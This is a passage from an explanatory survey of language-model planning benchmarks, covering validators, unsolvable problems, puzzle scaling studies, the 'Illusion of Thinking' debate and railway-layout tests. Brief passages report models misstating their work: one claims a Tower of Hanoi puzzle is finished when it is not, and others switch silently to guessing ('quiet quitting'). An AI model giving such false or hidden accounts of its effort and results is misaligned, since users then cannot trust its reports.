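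With a validator, this disadvantage largely disappears, and the model becomes a useful addition to the planners. Running both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu and keeping any valid plan would have solved at least 279 problems, many more than either solved alone. The planners still use far less computing power, running on one processor core and often finishing in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 problems, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

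The test also accepted plans of any length. Corrêa and colleagues expect conventional planners to keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (October 2026) reported that three newer models (OpenAI's Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5), working without tools, produced only legal and complete plans for sliding puzzles, but the plans were longer than necessary on average. Sliding puzzles have far simpler rules than Rovers, so this result does not show that these models would be as reliable on Rovers.

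### Problems with no solution

Some planning problems have no valid plan. For example, a hospital may have no bed that meets a patient's requirements, and a planner that always produces a plan will then break a rule. Counting valid plans doesn't measure whether a planner recognizes such problems, so researchers have to deliberately include unsolvable ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 block problems unsolvable by adding one impossible requirement to each goal. The o1-preview model recognised 27 of them as unsolvable. It wrote a complete plan for 54 and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19. On the version with random names, it recognised only 16, and it also declared 69 of 600 solvable problems impossible.

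A validator gives only limited help in showing that a problem has no solution, because rejecting one plan after another does not prove that every plan fails. A conventional planner can prove it by searching all reachable states, if there are few enough of them. A person can recognize some impossible goals without a search, such as a tower with block A on block B and B on A.

In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, GPT-4o and three other non-reasoning models recognised unsolvable tasks in 32 of 360 attempts, or 9%. More than half of the 22 successes with complete plans came from a single task, in which a robot could never pick anything up. The models wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so 32 of their 33 claims of impossibility were correct.

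Newer models do better, particularly when they reason first. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a study of mazes shown as images, included 28 mazes with no path to the exit. GPT-5.4 wrongly reported a path in 25 of them without reasoning, and in 6 (about one in five) with a medium amount of reasoning.

Models are also better at recognizing that a task is unsolvable when the obstacle is obvious. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), models noticed explicitly conflicting requirements far more often than missing information, which they often made up. GPT-5 was the most robust model on unsolvable tasks. This benchmark has no formal model of the rules that a program could use to check every action, so its scores are less exact than those from a validator.

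### Why another 2026 study found weaker planning

In the main results of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, from October 2026, the best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote complete plans, but only 40% when it acted step by step. These results seem hard to reconcile with a language model outscoring competition-winning planners, especially because the tasks were much smaller than the competition problems. The shortest plan for each task had between 2 and 63 steps.

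One study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on 50 tasks written for it, 40 of them solvable. The tasks covered five domains. Three were standard, and the two new ones were assigning internet traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in suitable beds. The models read the rules in English, and a validator checked each action against a hidden PDDL version of those rules.

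The choice of models probably explains most of the disagreement. The two OpenAI models date from mid-2024, and none of the four was trained to reason at length. On the ordinary PlanBench problems, GPT-4o had solved 36% and o1-preview 98%. In the competition domains, GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems and GPT-5 solved 205. The study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore gives good evidence about non-reasoning models but little about the best models of 2026.

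The English task descriptions are a less likely cause. GPT-4 did better on PlanBench in English than in PDDL, although a newer model might respond differently. Both studies also score complete plans in much the same way, since one forbidden action makes the whole plan invalid.

The two studies differ more clearly in the tests where a model acts step by step, because Corrêa and colleagues asked only for complete plans. Their results should therefore be compared with the score of 78%, not 40%.

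### Writing a plan and acting step by step

*Offline* planning means producing the whole plan before taking any action, and *online* planning means choosing each action while carrying out the task. In the online tests, each action counted as a call, as did each check of the rules or the current state. For each solvable task, the call limit was 20 or three times the number of steps in the shortest plan, whichever was larger.

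All four models did worse acting online than planning offline. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting online should be no harder, since a model can request the full description, write the same plan it would have written offline, and then carry out the steps in order. The call limit left enough room for every successful offline plan.

The models seldom used the extra information. They checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure. About two-thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks ended with a forbidden action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the models committed to individual actions before they had a complete plan.

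Ending a run after one forbidden action lowers the online scores by an unknown amount. With the best online method, GPT-4o succeeded in 40% of its runs and made a forbidden move in 47.5%. If the simulator had only rejected those moves, GPT-4o could have reached at most 87.5%, by recovering every time. Nobody tested how often it would recover. The rule alone can't explain why online planning did worse than offline planning, because a forbidden action ruins an offline plan too.

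Whether the rule is realistic depends on the task. Booking software can refuse an invalid request and let the user try again. But if a patient who needs isolation is put in a shared room, they may already have exposed others by the time someone notices.

### Costlier prompts

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also compared six ways of prompting for a complete plan and three ways of organising a model that acts online. The table gives the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each combination solved. *Tokens* are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost.

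| Method | Tokens per task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete plan** | | | | | |
| Direct: ask for the plan | 1,500 | 12.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Chain of thought: reason in writing first | 4,300 | 27.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 62.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve: list subgoals first | 2,900 | 17.5% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 65.0% |
| Step-Back: list the constraints first | 3,000 | 20.0% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 57.5% |
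| Self-Refine: criticise and revise the draft | 7,100 | 7.5% | 57.5% | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Tree of Thoughts: score several partial plans and extend the best | 32,300 | 17.5% | 42.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
| **Step by step** | | | | | |
| ReAct: reason before each action | 25,600 | 7.5% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflexion: also keep notes on mistakes | 28,700 | 7.5% | 35.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Critic: the same model reviews each action first | 45,100 | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% |

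Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the scores of three of the four models. Adding a critic did not reduce forbidden actions. The critic had the same history as the model it was checking and could not look up the state, so it had no new information for catching mistakes. Its rejections also used up calls, and 15% of its runs on solvable tasks hit the call limit.

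Written reasoning looks more promising. With it, GPT-4o solved nine tasks it had otherwise failed and failed one it had otherwise solved, a gain of 20 percentage points. But with only 40 tasks, a gain had to reach at least 25 points to pass a statistical test that allows for the number of comparisons, and no difference in the table passes. The study therefore leaves open whether simple reasoning prompts help. For Tree of Thoughts and the critic, the scores don't justify the extra computation. The test of Self-Refine was limited because its critique looked only for faults such as unknown names and bad formatting, not for broken preconditions.

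The average success rate for complete plans varied more across models (17% to 61%) than across prompting methods (28% to 48%).

### Rules about the whole plan

A precondition only has to hold when its action is taken, but safety rules often cover the whole plan. Examples are "this door must stay locked throughout" and "after entering this room, you must at some point move the box". *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) tested such rules, called temporal constraints, in Blocksworld and four other domains.

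Their program first finds a shortest plan for an ordinary problem and then adds a rule that this plan breaks. In one example, an agent has to reach a red ball, and the shortest plan takes four actions and goes through a green door. The program adds a rule that the green door must stay locked, and two other requirements about a room and a box. The shortest plan then takes 14 actions, because the agent has to go through two other doors.

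To find and check such plans, the program rewrites the problem so that its ordinary conditions and effects include the constraints. A conventional planner can then confirm that a solution exists and find the length of the shortest one, and a standard validator can check the model's answer. The parser is more lenient than PlanBench's, since it replaces any action that does not match the required format with the closest legal name.

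Mantenoglou and colleagues tested GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, as well as several non-reasoning models. All of them worked without tools and had to find a shortest plan. In Blocksworld, o3's success rate fell as follows:

| Number of constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest valid plan found by o3 | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

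The requirement to find a shortest plan explains only part of this decline. On most problems with ten constraints, most of the models failed to produce a valid plan of any length. The non-reasoning models usually failed with more than one constraint. Adding constraints also makes the shortest plan longer, so these results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from remembering more rules and how much comes from planning more steps. The models date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

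The failed plans for the red-ball problem contain different kinds of error. o3 tried to pick up a box it was not facing, and Claude tried to put the box down in front of a door, where there was no free space. Both steps violate ordinary preconditions. DeepSeek-R1 reached for the ball and never moved the box, which broke one of the added constraints. A validator using only the original domain file would not have caught that omission, because that file does not require moving the box.

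## Puzzles made harder one step at a time

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 11 of the 45 Blocksworld problems in the competition test. Those problems differed in size, starting position and goal, so the score doesn't show how hard a problem must be before the model starts to fail. Researchers can find that point more directly by keeping the rules fixed and raising one setting, such as the number of pieces. If a model solves the small versions, it can follow the rules and use the answer format, so its failures on larger versions must have another cause.

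The Tower of Hanoi is a favourite puzzle for this. It has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. This requires moving the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to the third peg, and then moving the other disks on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023, all by the same method.

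### Apple's experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this approach at Apple with four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty square | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
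| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to *n* |

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning, and the reasoning model o3-mini. All date from late 2024 or early 2025. The models worked without tools and answered each puzzle 25 times. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator replayed every answer, and any answer with an illegal move counted as a failure.

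On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, every model scored close to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues called a collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves), but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. In River Crossing, Claude already failed with three pairs, going wrong as early as the fourth of 11 moves.

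The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they unexpectedly began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models lacked a general ability to solve planning problems.

### Objections and replies

The paper drew wide press coverage and quick rebuttals. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, argued that the models had failed because they lacked space to write out the answer. Each move takes about ten tokens, so the list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the output limit. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

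In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and replied that the failures began far below the limit. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Lawsen accepts that the models failed before they ran out of space, and suggests that they misjudged how much space they had. That misjudgment could explain why an answer stops early, but not why it contains an illegal move partway through.

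Both faults can occur in the same answer. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints a seven-disk solution by Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended reasoning. The first 22 moves are correct, but the 23rd puts disk 5 on a peg that holds the smaller disk 3. The answer ends at move 63 with the statement that all the disks have reached the goal, although the puzzle needs 127 moves. The full list of moves would have taken only about 1,300 tokens.

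Lawsen correctly objected that Apple's original River Crossing test included impossible puzzles. The larger versions used a three-person boat, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs. A model that recognised this would still have scored zero. The revised version leaves these puzzles out. Shojaee and colleagues replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

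Lawsen also questioned the demand for a full list of moves. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. The full list would have had 32,767 moves and taken about 330,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They had also found that the models did no better when the prompt contained the solution method.

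The two sides were measuring different abilities. A model that writes the program can state the method, which is enough for a user who can run the program. Writing the program doesn't show that the model can follow the method for 255 moves without an error, which unaided planning requires.

A smaller objection was that the original Blocks World prompt asked for the fewest moves, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. The models may therefore have spent effort on a requirement that the simulator didn't check. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the fewest moves.

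### What a re-run found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the first two objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each puzzle ten times. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position already reached. No single answer was long, yet the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, so output limits were not the main problem, at least for this model. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with four or more disks. They rarely broke a rule, but they moved disks back and forth without finishing.

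The River Crossing results changed much more. Using only solvable puzzles, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That takes almost 200 crossings, but they repeat a simple pattern: two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, and few sequences of crossings solve them. The model also had little trouble with a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. The early collapse in River Crossing therefore does not apply to reasoning models in general.

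These results also show that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty when comparing puzzles. A solver who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi never has to search for the next move, while a river crossing puzzle with few moves can take several attempts to solve.

### Nine puzzles and a corridor

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles, each with five or more difficulty levels. Five require a sequence of moves: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing, Rubik's Cube and measuring water with two jugs. The other four, such as Sudoku and graph colouring, require values that satisfy many conditions at once. The models ranged from leading ones of late 2025 to one from Apple's experiment: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus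 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of its attempts and Gemini 3 Pro in more than 70%. The average success rate fell most between levels 3 and 4. The ranking varied by puzzle. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, and only DeepSeek solved a Rubik's Cube at level 6.

Utsho and colleagues define the *collapse threshold* as the difficulty at which accuracy falls most steeply:

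λ* = arg max |d Acc(λ)/dλ|

Here λ is the difficulty setting and Acc(λ) is the success rate at that setting. Every declining curve has a steepest point (or several equally steep ones), so this formula gives a threshold even for a gentle decline. To show that a collapse is abrupt, one also has to report how far the success rate falls and over what range of difficulty.

The same paper also uses "collapse" in two other ways. When classifying single answers, Utsho and colleagues use it for output that is incomplete or that their program cannot read, and they count complete answers that break a rule separately. In their summary chart, a model's collapse threshold is the highest level it solves reliably. The category for single answers is a problem for the dispute over Apple's results because it groups a model that cut a long list short with one that lost track of the puzzle.

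*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in which length is almost the only difficulty. Each puzzle has one box in a straight corridor, with the player at one end and the goal at the other. The solution is one move repeated, so the model only has to work out how many times. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b solved short corridors, but their accuracy declined beyond about 25 moves and fell to almost zero in the longest corridors.

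Monti and colleagues attribute most of the errors to miscounting, which compounds as the corridor gets longer. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well models search for a plan, but it does show that a plan can fail because the model gets something as basic as the size of the map wrong. For the same reason, giving GPT-5-mini a conventional planner helped only modestly. The model had to describe the corridor in PDDL and often got its length wrong, so the planner returned a correct solution to a different problem.

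Monti and colleagues did not find the drop in effort that Apple had reported. Their models wrote more reasoning as the corridors grew, and in the longest ones they often repeated themselves until they reached the token limit. But the drop does occur outside Apple's puzzles. In *RELIC* (2026), Petty, Hu and colleagues gave models a set of grammar rules and asked whether the rules could produce a given string of symbols. Even the most advanced reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, tested in April 2025, wrote less reasoning as the problems became harder. Where the reasoning was visible, models had switched from working through the rules to guessing. The answer was only "yes" or "no", so the need to leave room for a long list can't explain the drop. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting", because a user who sees only the answer can't tell that it happened.

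### Two studies of sliding puzzles

A sliding puzzle has numbered tiles and one empty space on a square board. A tile next to the space can slide into it, and the goal is to put the numbers in order. The two studies described here, published eleven months apart, had very different results.

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on 50 random 3-by-3 puzzles in November 2025. Puzzles of this size can need up to 31 moves, but any valid solution counted, even if it was longer than necessary. GPT-5-Thinking had the best unaided result, solving 30% of the puzzles with a prompt that demonstrated a search method. Illegal moves were the main cause of failure for Gemini and usually for Llama. GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% when it was given up to three more attempts,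 feedback on its errors, and the length of the shortest solution. Its solutions then averaged 49 moves, against a minimum of 21.

In the next test, the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal. At each turn, the model received the board, a list of the legal moves and its previous move, and it chose the next move. No model solved any of the puzzles. Every run of GPT-5-Thinking ended because it returned to an earlier position, while GPT-5-mini usually kept making moves until it reached the limit of 50.

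Schepanowski and Ling read this as evidence of weak planning. But a model asked for a whole solution can work out a route and follow it, whereas here it had to choose again at every turn. The prompt also didn't list the positions it had already visited. The result shows that a list of legal moves is not enough for the models to reach a goal, but the conditions differed in other ways, so it doesn't show that they plan worse when illegal moves are ruled out.

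Ling and Yezhou Cheng ran the later study, *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, in October 2026. They used 4-by-4 boards, some with one to three blocked squares, and asked for the shortest complete solution in a single answer without tools. The main set had 320 boards with shortest solutions of 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. Each model tried each board three times, which gives 960 answers per model:

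| Model | Illegal move | Legal, but misses the goal | Completed | Economy (*E*) | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 0 | 0 | 960 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 960 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 960 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 142 | 802 | 0.558 | 0.466 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17 | 135 | 808 | 0.541 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46 | 338 | 576 | 0.629 | 0.377 |
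| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 389 | 538 | 0.615 | 0.344 |

The last column is *success-weighted plan efficiency*, the product of three measures:

SPE = *R* × *Q* × *E*

*R* is the share of all plans that contain no illegal move. *Q* is the share of legal plans that reach the goal. *E*, or economy, is the length of the shortest solution divided by the length of the model's solution, averaged over the completed plans. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 944 of 960 plans were legal, so *R* = 0.983. Of those 944 plans, 802 reached the goal, so *Q* = 0.850. *E* was 0.558, so the product of the three measures is 0.983 × 0.850 × 0.558 = 0.466.

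The separate factors are more useful than their product. Luna's completed plans were shorter relative to the minimum than Sol's, but Luna completed far fewer, and a larger share of the boards it solved were easy. Most of the cheaper models' failures were legal plans that did not reach the goal, so a validator that checked only preconditions would have accepted them.

Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 also completed all 240 attempts each on a further 80 boards, with shortest solutions of 50 or 60 moves. No failures in 1,200 attempts is strong evidence of reliability on this task. If the attempts were independent, a true failure rate above about 0.25% would be unlikely. But the solutions became more wasteful as the minimum grew, as their economy shows:

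| Shortest solution | 10 or 20 moves | 30 moves | 40 moves | 50 or 60 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.630 | 0.450 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.919 | 0.790 | 0.600 | 0.420 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.855 | 0.730 | 0.540 | 0.370 |

On the longest boards, Astra used an average of 126 moves where 55 would have been enough. Those boards all had two or three blocked squares, which may explain part of the last drop, but the mix of boards was the same from 10 to 40 moves. Although the prompt asked for a shortest solution, Astra found one in only 26.7% of its attempts on the main set, Fable 5 in 24.0% and Opus 5.5 in 10.1%. Astra therefore scores 100% if any valid solution counts (satisficing planning) but 27% if only a shortest one does (optimal planning). The difference can matter in practice, for example in a hospital, where a plan that follows every rule may still be bad because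 it moves patients twice as often as necessary.

Better models are probably the main reason for the contrast with 2025, but the boards also differed. Cheng and Ling chose boards that can be solved with moves that each bring a tile closer to its place, while random boards often require moving a tile away from its place. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, completed 56% of the 4-by-4 attempts, while the larger GPT-5-Thinking had solved at most 30% of the random 3-by-3 puzzles unaided. This suggests the later boards were easier in some respects despite their size. Nobody has published results for the newest models on the earlier set of 50.

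### Does a sudden collapse show a lack of reasoning?

Utsho and colleagues propose that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually, whereas one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. Yet they also use the compounding formula, which predicts an abrupt fall in the Tower of Hanoi even if the error rate per move never changes:

| Disks | Moves | Success with 99.5% accuracy per move | Success with 99.9% accuracy per move |
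|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0% | 2% |

Each added disk roughly squares the success rate. The curve appears to drop suddenly because it is plotted against the number of disks, while the errors depend on the number of moves.

Apple's figures for DeepSeek-R1 fit this account reasonably well. The model solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it would solve the nine-disk puzzle about 3% of the time, or less than once in 25 attempts, and Apple reported that its performance collapsed at nine disks. The early position of the first error also fits. At 99% accuracy per move, about half of all attempts go wrong within 69 moves, whether the puzzle needs 255 moves or 1,023.

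Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most probable next word. The model still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. But this setting removes only the randomness in choosing words, and the most probable word can still be wrong. The Tower of Hanoi also has only one starting position for each number of disks, so repeated runs at temperature zero should be nearly identical and either all succeed or all fail. That makes the curve steeper whatever the cause of the errors.

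When the number of moves rises in equal steps, the decline looks much more gradual. In the October 2026 sliding puzzles, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's legal plans that reached the goal fell from 94.2% at 10 moves to 76.6% at 40, where simple compounding would predict 79%. Claude Haiku 4.5's share fell from 80.4% to 31.9%, compared with a predicted 42%. Neither model's share dropped suddenly. Compounding is only a rough guide here, because the models' solutions grew longer at a faster rate than the shortest ones.

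Errors compounding at a constant rate can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly but failed an 11-move river crossing. Its accuracy per move must have been far lower on the crossing, either because the choices were harder or, as Shojaee and colleagues suggest, because such puzzles were rarer in its training data. Compounding also doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder. That finding is better evidence of a flaw in how they reasoned than the collapse in accuracy is.

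A sudden collapse in accuracy shows that a model isn't following the method exactly, since a program that did would solve ten disks as reliably as three. But a person writing out 1,023 moves by hand would probably make a mistake too, and few people would conclude that the person can't reason. The accuracy curve doesn't show whether the model chose a bad move, lost track of the disks or miscopied a move it had worked out correctly.

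## Experiments that test the single steps and the whole plan

To find out why plans fail, researchers have to separate choosing the steps from carrying them out. Some use the same problems to test a model on the parts of a task and on the whole task. Others write the plan themselves and ask the model only to follow it.

### The compositionality gap

An early result of this kind came from question answering rather than planning. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions that combine two facts. To say when a novel's author was born, for example, a model needs to know who wrote the novel and when that person was born. The models often answered the two separate questions correctly but the combined question wrongly, which Press and colleagues called the *compositionality gap*.

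*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples in which a model gets *x* → *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*) → *g*(*f*(*x*)) right but *x* → *g*(*f*(*x*)) wrong. In the example, *x* is the novel, *f* gives its author and *g* gives a person's year of birth. The study found the same gap in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models answered both simple questions correctly but got the combined one wrong in up to 18% of cases. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) links the gap to training data. Its models could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but they mostly failed when asked for "the birthday of X's friend" for a held-out group of people.

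These questions leave out much of what makes planning hard. Their wording already determines which two facts to combine, whereas a planner has to choose the steps.

### Reading, predicting and building a railway

Li and colleagues compared single steps with the whole plan on a task where the model does have to choose. Their test, Railbound-Bench, uses the rules of the puzzle game Railbound. Each puzzle is a grid with some rails, numbered cars and an engine. The model adds a limited number of track pieces and submits the complete layout. A simulator then moves all the cars at once, one cell per step. The layout works only if every car reaches the engine in numerical order without leaving the rails or hitting another car. Many puzzles also have tunnels, stations where a car must stop, gates that open when a car crosses a button, or track switches that change each time a car enters them.

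In November 2026, Li and colleagues gave the reasoning model GPT-6.1 Terra several tasks on the same 180 puzzles, without tools, and ran each task three times:

| Task | Board shown as an image | Board written as text |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the board exactly | 97.2% | Not tested |
| Predict four later states of a working layout | 70.2% | 91.3% |
| Predict four later states of a failing layout | 79.8% | 90.2% |
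| Build a layout that works, first attempt | 22.8% | 24.3% |

A prediction counted only if the model gave the correct position and heading of every car, and the setting of every gate and switch, after 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps.

Li and colleagues compare the 91.3% for prediction with the 22.8% for building, but the first figure comes from text and the second from images. When both tasks use the same kind of input, the gap is still large, at 91% to 24% for text and 70% to 23% for images.

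Misreading the board explains few of the failures. Terra copied the board exactly in 525 of the 540 runs, but in 406 of those its first layout for the same puzzle still failed. Not knowing the rules is not the main cause either. Leaving out the rules for gates, stations and other mechanisms lowered first-attempt success from 22.8% to 16.9%, so the model had been using them. It could also learn a missing rule from two example runs on other boards. With images, it got all the requested states right 39.6% of the time without the rule, 64.1% with the examples and 69.0% with the written rule.

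The prediction task is easier than simulating a whole run because it stops after ten steps, and most runs last longer. With text, the share of correct states fell from 99.1% after one step to 93.3% after ten. Terra also tended to miss effects that travel across the board. On 22 puzzles, the researchers changed one cell some distance from a car's starting point. Terra's predictions were right 92.4% of the time when the change did not affect the car's route and 78.8% when it did. Both figures are more than three times its success rate at building.

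Building a layout requires finding a candidate as well as checking it. Good layouts are rare. Li and colleagues generated 200,000 at random for the 1,000-puzzle set from which the 180 come, and 18 worked. But Terra predicted failing layouts almost as well as working ones, so it could probably have rejected many of its own bad drafts by simulating them first.

The token counts suggest that Terra seldom did so at length. On the 1,000-puzzle set, it wrote roughly 1,600 tokens per answer, including its reasoning, and solved 31.9% of the puzzles at the first attempt. The stronger GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 8,500 and solved 66.8%. Writing more is not enough, however, since Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote about 67,000 tokens per answer and solved only 26.6%.

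### When routes interact

Terra and Sol also fail in different ways. Two-thirds of Terra's failed first layouts on the 1,000-puzzle set sent a car off the rails, and the checking program could not read another sixth. Sol usually connected each car to its destination. Of its failures, 47% came from cars colliding, arriving in the wrong order or entering the wrong engine. On a separate set of 200 hard puzzles, this share rose to 59%. The simulator stops at the first failure, so a derailment may hide a collision that would have come later. Part of the difference therefore arises because Sol's layouts run longer before failing.

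Sol's conflicting routes resemble the faulty block plan, whose two halves worked separately but not together.

Puzzles with many shared routes might be harder for any solver. To check this, Li and colleagues counted how many choices a conventional search program explored before it solved each puzzle, then compared puzzles that took similar search effort. Among puzzles that took medium effort, Terra solved 76% within five attempts when the cars shared at most two cells of track, but only 4% when they shared more than twelve. Sol's rate fell from 100% to 80%.

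Li and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that included search effort, board size and other properties of each puzzle. For Terra, an increase of one standard deviation in shared track cut the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about two-thirds, and the same increase in search effort cut them by a little over half. For Sol, shared track had no clear effect, but traffic in opposite directions on the same rails cut the odds by about a third, and search effort cut them by about two-thirds. Interacting routes therefore add difficulty for both models, but for Sol, the stronger model, search effort matters more than interaction. These are correlations, and the interaction measures come from one known solution per puzzle, although a model might find another in which the routes cross less.

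*BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a test of planning under constraints in Bangla, shows a similar contrast between judging and building. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.0% when it had to choose a label, such as whether a person is eligible, and 68.6% when it had to construct a schedule. The labels and schedules belong to different problems, so this comparison is less direct than the one in the railway test. GPT-6 Luna's plans were right 96.0% of the time on easy problems and 69.0% on hard ones.

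### Fixing one fault and causing another

After a failed layout, Terra saw images of the end of the run and submitted a new layout. In 175 of 417 first revisions, the car got safely past the place where it had failed. Only 43 of those 175 layouts worked, and the other 132 failed somewhere else.

For comparison, Li and colleagues had the model start each of the same 417 puzzles afresh, without seeing its failed answer. Seventy of the new layouts cleared the old fault, and 18 of those worked. Feedback more than doubled the number of faults cleared, but only about a quarter of the layouts that cleared the old fault worked, with or without feedback. The feedback helped the model fix the fault it was shown but did little for the rest of the layout. This comparison is rough because the layouts that cleared the fault with feedback and those that cleared it without feedback come from partly different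 puzzles.

The first revision produced a working layout in 56 cases with feedback and 33 without it, counting layouts that worked for any reason, such as by taking the car along another route. But feedback makes each attempt longer. With a budget of 40,000 tokens per puzzle, fresh attempts solved 40.6% and revisions solved 39.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison may have put revisions at a disadvantage, because the model could revise at most four times but could start afresh up to 64 times. With a budget of 20,000 tokens, revising solved more puzzles than starting afresh.

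Stronger models repair more of their failed solutions. On the 200 hard puzzles, Sol eventually solved 58 of the 139 it had first failed, and GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 161. None of the other seven models recovered more than 8% of its failures. Users of such a system therefore need to recheck the whole plan after every correction, including the steps that passed last time.

### Mathematics problems with the intermediate answers supplied

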